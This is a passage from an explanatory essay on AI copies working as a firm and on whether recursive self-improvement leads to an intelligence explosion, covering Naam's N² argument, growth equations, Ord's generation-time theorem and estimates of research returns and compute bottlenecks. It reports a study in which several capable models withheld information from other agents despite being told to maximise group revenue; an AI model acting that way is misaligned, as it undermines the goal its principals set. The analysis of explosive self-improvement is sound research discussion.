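Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms that people overlook the advantages AI workers would have as a group. A firm cannot hire a thousand copies of a brilliant engineer, but it could run a thousand copies of an AI, each with all of the original's skills and unwritten know-how. It could also run many copies of the AI that manages the firm. Those copies could read every report and combine what they learned, while a human chief executive has time to read only a few summaries.

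Copying AI agents would avoid some of the problems that limit human teams. A copy needs none of the training that held up Brooks's project, and it can start with everything in the original's working memory. If the copies share the same goal, they also have no reason to hide spare capacity from whoever coordinates them, as Soviet managers did from central planners.

A firm cannot assume that its AI workers will cooperate just because they are copies of one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a task in which agents could help one another without losing anything themselves, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing largely fixed this, and weaker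 models did about twice as well when given an explicit procedure, so cooperation may be easy to arrange.

Copies also stop being identical once they start work, because each learns different things. Today they mostly have to share what they learn by writing it down, and a summary loses detail whether a person or an AI writes it. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day share their internal states directly, which could make communication much more efficient.

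The strongest objection to relying on copies of a model is that they all have the same weaknesses. If attempts are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, 45 attempts have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. But suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the rest. One copy still solves 5 per cent of the set on average, but 45 copies solve only about half of it, and adding more can't raise the total above half. Checking the answers doesn't help, because no copy ever produces a right answer to the remaining problems.

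Giving copies different instructions can make them behave less alike, which is presumably why OpenAI told its groups to try different approaches. Using different models adds more variety, but the firm then has to find several good models instead of one, which removes part of the advantage of copying. Human colleagues also make the same mistakes as each other, especially if they trained at the same place or are afraid to contradict the boss. Even so, a hundred engineers reviewing the same design will probably notice more kinds of mistake than a hundred copies of the best engineer among them.

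## Does rising difficulty stop AI from improving itself?

Developers also use AI for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. A better AI may find the next improvement sooner and use it to find another. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. A common objection is that improvements become harder to find as AI gets better, perhaps fast enough to stop the loop.

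### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made an early version of this objection in October 2011, in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected AI to surpass people by 2045 and the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves's argument that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more" because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They called this the complexity brake.

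AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises an argument for why the brake matters for AI. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously. Even a complete map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with birds, in which a programmer with a full diagram of a bird's anatomy would still not know from it how to simulate the bird's flight.

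In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had ignored a book written to answer such criticisms. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he argued that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The genome contains the design, and after compression it holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. This is a good reply to the claim that the design must be enormous, but a short description can still be hard to understand. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have studied their consequences for thousands of years.

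The dispute about the brain matters less now, because developers have mostly tried to build AI from scratch. Neural networks resemble brains only loosely, and developers can train them without knowing in detail how brains or the networks themselves work. But rising difficulty could still slow AI research itself.

### Where Naam's 70 per cent comes from

In early 2014, Ramez Naam quantified the objection in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He concluded that this would not lead to runaway self-improvement.

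Suppose the team that builds an AI is at level 1, and that designing a mind at level N takes N² units of ability. An AI at level 2 has 2 units of ability, so the best mind it can design is at level √2, or about 1.41, which is 71 per cent of its own level. That mind can design one at level 1.19, and so on down towards 1. But by the same rule, the team could not have designed anything above level 1, including the AI at level 2 that the example starts with.

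Naam's second post avoids this problem by assuming that makers at level 1 can build an AI at level 2, so a maker at level x builds an AI at level 2√x. The sequence is now 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4. Every AI is better than its maker, but by less each time. A reader, Paul Baumbart, drew curves for several degrees of difficulty, and Naam concluded from them that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway.

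Where the sequence levels off depends heavily on the exponent. The limit is 2.83 times the level of the original makers if difficulty grows as N³, and 2,048 times if it grows as N^1.1. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the test should be whether intelligence stops far above the human level, not whether it reaches "escape velocity". Neither Good nor the writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a singularity, required intelligence to grow for ever.

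Naam's rule also requires each AI to design a mind from nothing. The essay points out that an AI could copy itself instead, so its successor need never be worse. Improving the copy then takes only the difference in work between the two levels. Going from level 1 to level 2 takes 2² − 1² = 3 units of work. If makers at level 1 can do 3 units per generation, an AI at level 2 can do 6, which is enough to raise its copy to level √(4 + 6), or about 3.16.

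| Rule, with difficulty growing as N² | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh, and level 1 can build level 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 | falls towards 1 |
| Starts afresh, and level 1 can build level 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | rises towards 4 |
| Builds on earlier work | 2 | 3.16 | 4.41 | 5.72 | gains about 1.5 per generation |

In the bottom row, growth becomes steady because the work the AI can do and the work needed for one more level both grow in proportion to N. At level N, one more level takes about 2N units of work, and the AI can do 3N. The difficulty is the same in all three rows, so we can't tell from "N squared" alone whether AI will get worse, level off or keep improving.

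Hardware is also fixed in all three rows. Naam's curves included any better hardware the AI might design, but not the extra machines its owners might buy. If the owners double the hardware for each new generation, and twice the hardware does twice the work, then even AIs that start afresh go from 2 to 4, 8 and 16 instead of levelling off at 4.

One of Naam's critics, Hertling (2014), offered an analogy rather than a calculation. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

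### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

An AI can use its work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more work. The dispute is over how much more, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k further neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

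In the "fizzle" case, k is below 1 because tasks are exponentially hard, so w units of work improve the AI by only log(w). With base-2 logarithms, a million units of work produce a gain of about 20. If the AI adds those 20 units to the million, its next gain is larger by only about 0.00003. But this calculation assumes that each unit of gain adds one unit of work. If each unit instead doubled the work the AI could do, a gain of 20 would multiply its work by about a million.

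In the "combustion" case, k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, which has grown by reinvesting its output. AI gradually takes over more of the work and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

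In the "explosion" case, k is well above 1. Yudkowsky's main evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the previous step. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could. The evolutionary evidence is thin, because it comes from a single lineage and cannot show how hard going beyond the human level is. The argument about brains is stronger, but it shows only that AI has an extra way to improve and leaves the size of the gain unknown.

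The philosopher David Chalmers makes an intelligence explosion depend on a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in an AI's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Naam's N² rule breaks this condition for AIs that start afresh, since a designer twice as good produces a design only 41 per cent better. According to *Why AI may not foom*, Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the thesis. The essay describes each possible improvement by how much it would raise performance and how much intellectual work it would take. An AI would naturally start with the easy or especially fruitful improvements, so later ones would tend to raise performance less for the same work.

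### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to write down returns of this kind. In the form that Ord discusses, it is

dA/dt = k × A^r.

A measures the AI's ability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace, and r determines how the pace changes as A grows. The table starts from an ability of 1 and a growth rate of 50 per cent a year (k = 0.5).

| r | Type of growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
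|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | slower and slower | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0 | linear | 3.5 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 5.1 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | exponential | 12 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 18 | 1,024 | infinite |

As ability rises, the percentage growth rate falls if r is below 1 and stays constant if r is 1. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Naam's N² difficulty corresponds to an r of 0 when each generation builds on earlier work.

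A common way to derive r combines the productivity of researchers with their numbers:

1. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones wrote the rate of technical progress as dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant.
2. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 62 per cent more.
3. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. It does the same job as d in the formula of Bloom and colleagues.
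4. Suppose that AI does all the research. Then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power and A is the amount of research labour that each unit of it supplies.
5. Putting this into Jones's formula gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β), so r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, research output rises by 62 per cent, but each further 1 per cent gain in A takes 41 per cent more work, so the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent. If β is 1 instead, each 1 per cent gain takes twice as much work, and the growth rate falls by about 19 per cent.

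The estimates of Bloom and colleagues, which assume that λ is 1, vary widely by field. If AI research were like the development of computer chips, where β is about 0.2, r would be 1.8. If it were like research in the whole American economy, where β is about 3, r would be −1. Even then, progress would slow but never stop. Ord points out that this is partly a feature of the formula, because other equations can put a ceiling on A.

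In this derivation, A measures how efficiently AI does research that people could already do. Ord therefore prefers to call the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". This explosion is a kind of minimum, because an AI could also use its labour to become more intelligent.

### How long does one round take?

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI's abilities to become infinite. Researchers use such equations to describe growth only until some limit applies. But many models, like the one above, treat all growth faster than exponential as growth towards infinity, which Ord shows is a mistake.

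If AI's ability A grows according to dA/dt = A × log(A), with natural logarithms, an ability of 2 rises to 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times. It could arise if each of A researchers contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, for example because they learned a little from one another's work. The equation falls in a very narrow band between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. The band becomes much wider when we account for the time AI takes to go once round the self-improvement loop, which Ord calls the generation time.

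Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave this example in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But suppose each doubling takes at least a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The computers are then 32 times faster after about 46 months, and their speed doubles once a month from there. After five years they are about 260,000 times faster, an extreme but finite increase.

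Ord's theorem generalises this. Ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If each generation takes some minimum time, even one second, the first condition fails no matter how much AI gains per generation. If the second condition holds, the size of the gains affects how quickly ability gets large, but not whether it reaches infinity.

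Rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter and still not fit into a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, although the first million rounds take only 14 years. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years. Ord gives an example of each. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time. Yet if both start at 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits after little more than two years, while the second takes almost nine years to reach 10. Whether growth is heading for infinity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic it will be within anyone's lifetime.

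Yudkowsky's reactor example illustrates the same point about time. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow enough to control because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appear only after a delay. With the same k but without those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Generation times in AI research vary enormously. Ord's examples range from seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds a model, through months, for improving how developers train models, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. An AI that only rewrote the software around itself would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and describes a path that seems plausible on that assumption:

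1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and ability grows exponentially at a much faster rate than before.
4. Ability approaches some limit and levels off.

The limit might be the ability allowed by the best possible use of the available chips, or it might be much lower. For example, AI might lack the data to learn certain skills, or the growing complexity of the system might eventually cancel out each improvement. Allen's brake would stop the process in the fourth stage, but nobody knows at what level of ability.

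Faster exponential growth could be a serious problem in itself. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year, and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

### What the record of AI research suggests

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a case for acceleration. They start from the point when AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software, and ask how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the model above, this ratio is λ/β. If it is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI more than twice as efficient, so the same chips supply more than twice as much research labour. The next doubling needs only twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time.

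*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its estimate with others. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision, Davidson and Thomas Houlden also studied computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
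| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which supports Eth and Davidson, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The estimates may also be too high for this purpose, because researchers had more computing power each year during the period studied, and some of the gains may have come from that rather than from their work. In a software intelligence explosion, by definition, AI progress accelerates without more hardware or human researchers.

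Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Earlier models combine them into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both to improve. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot do new kinds of task, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it learns new tasks but does not become more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to do more and more work.

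Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so doubling research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Growth would stay steady if doubling research exactly doubled efficiency.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. The spread of task lengths in METR's test implies that each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), and the threshold is again 1.

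The step from time horizons to research tasks seems the weakest. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, but models fail at some shorter tasks and finish some longer ones. METR's tasks may also be easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job, such as deciding which question to study.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Efficiency was above the threshold in 56 per cent of them and capability in 85 per cent. An explosion occurred in the 49 per cent where both were above it. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

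The simulations are more useful for showing what we need to measure. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them, and uncertainty about how fast it improves accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it improved fastest. One of Tadepalli's sources implies that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls to about a third each year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies that efficiency improves by about 9 per cent a year.

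A return just above the threshold would not make much difference at first. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent if the return is 1.07, cuts it by about a third if the return is 0.45, and nearly triples it if the return is 2.52. The model also leaves out generation time, so every explosion in it reaches infinity on a definite date. By Ord's theorem, a minimum generation time would rule that out, but growth could still accelerate for a while.

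### Can cleverer researchers make up for missing chips?

Sceptics argue that estimates like these ignore the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and Tadepalli's model does leave it out. A million AI researchers could think of a million ways to improve a model, but if they all share the computers that a thousand people used before, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

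To make this objection testable, Whitfill and Wu treat research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, and ask how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies increase the computing they use per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are good substitutes, and cleverer researchers could make up for a lack of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully.

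If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, computing power limits the benefit of extra labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that spent equally on researchers and computing could only double its research effort, even with an unlimited supply of free researchers. An intelligence explosion would then require improvements to become *easier* to find as AI got better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

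They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured computing power in the usual way, as a number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

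An invented example shows how both answers can fit the same history. Suppose wages double, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and companies respond by using 100 times as much computing per researcher. Computing has become 20 times cheaper relative to wages and its use has risen even more, so it looks like a good substitute for labour, with an elasticity of about 1.5. Now suppose the largest models have also become 100 times bigger. A full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to wages, yet companies run just as many per researcher. By this count, the elasticity is zero, and companies seem unable to replace experiments with people at all.

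Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this in effect fixes the number of full-size experiments, so the second estimate may largely reflect the assumption. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, under a different way of pricing computing power.

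Much depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can do 1,000 of them with the computing needed for one full-size run. If AI kept getting better at learning from small runs, a fixed number of chips could support more and more research. This would not work for improvements that help only at large scale, like the new design in Davidson's example. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure how well labour and computing can replace each other.

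Even if experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, AI could keep improving because companies keep adding chips. Progress would then depend on how quickly they could get more chips. AI could speed that up only by improving chip design and manufacturing, and some of those improvements take years or decades.
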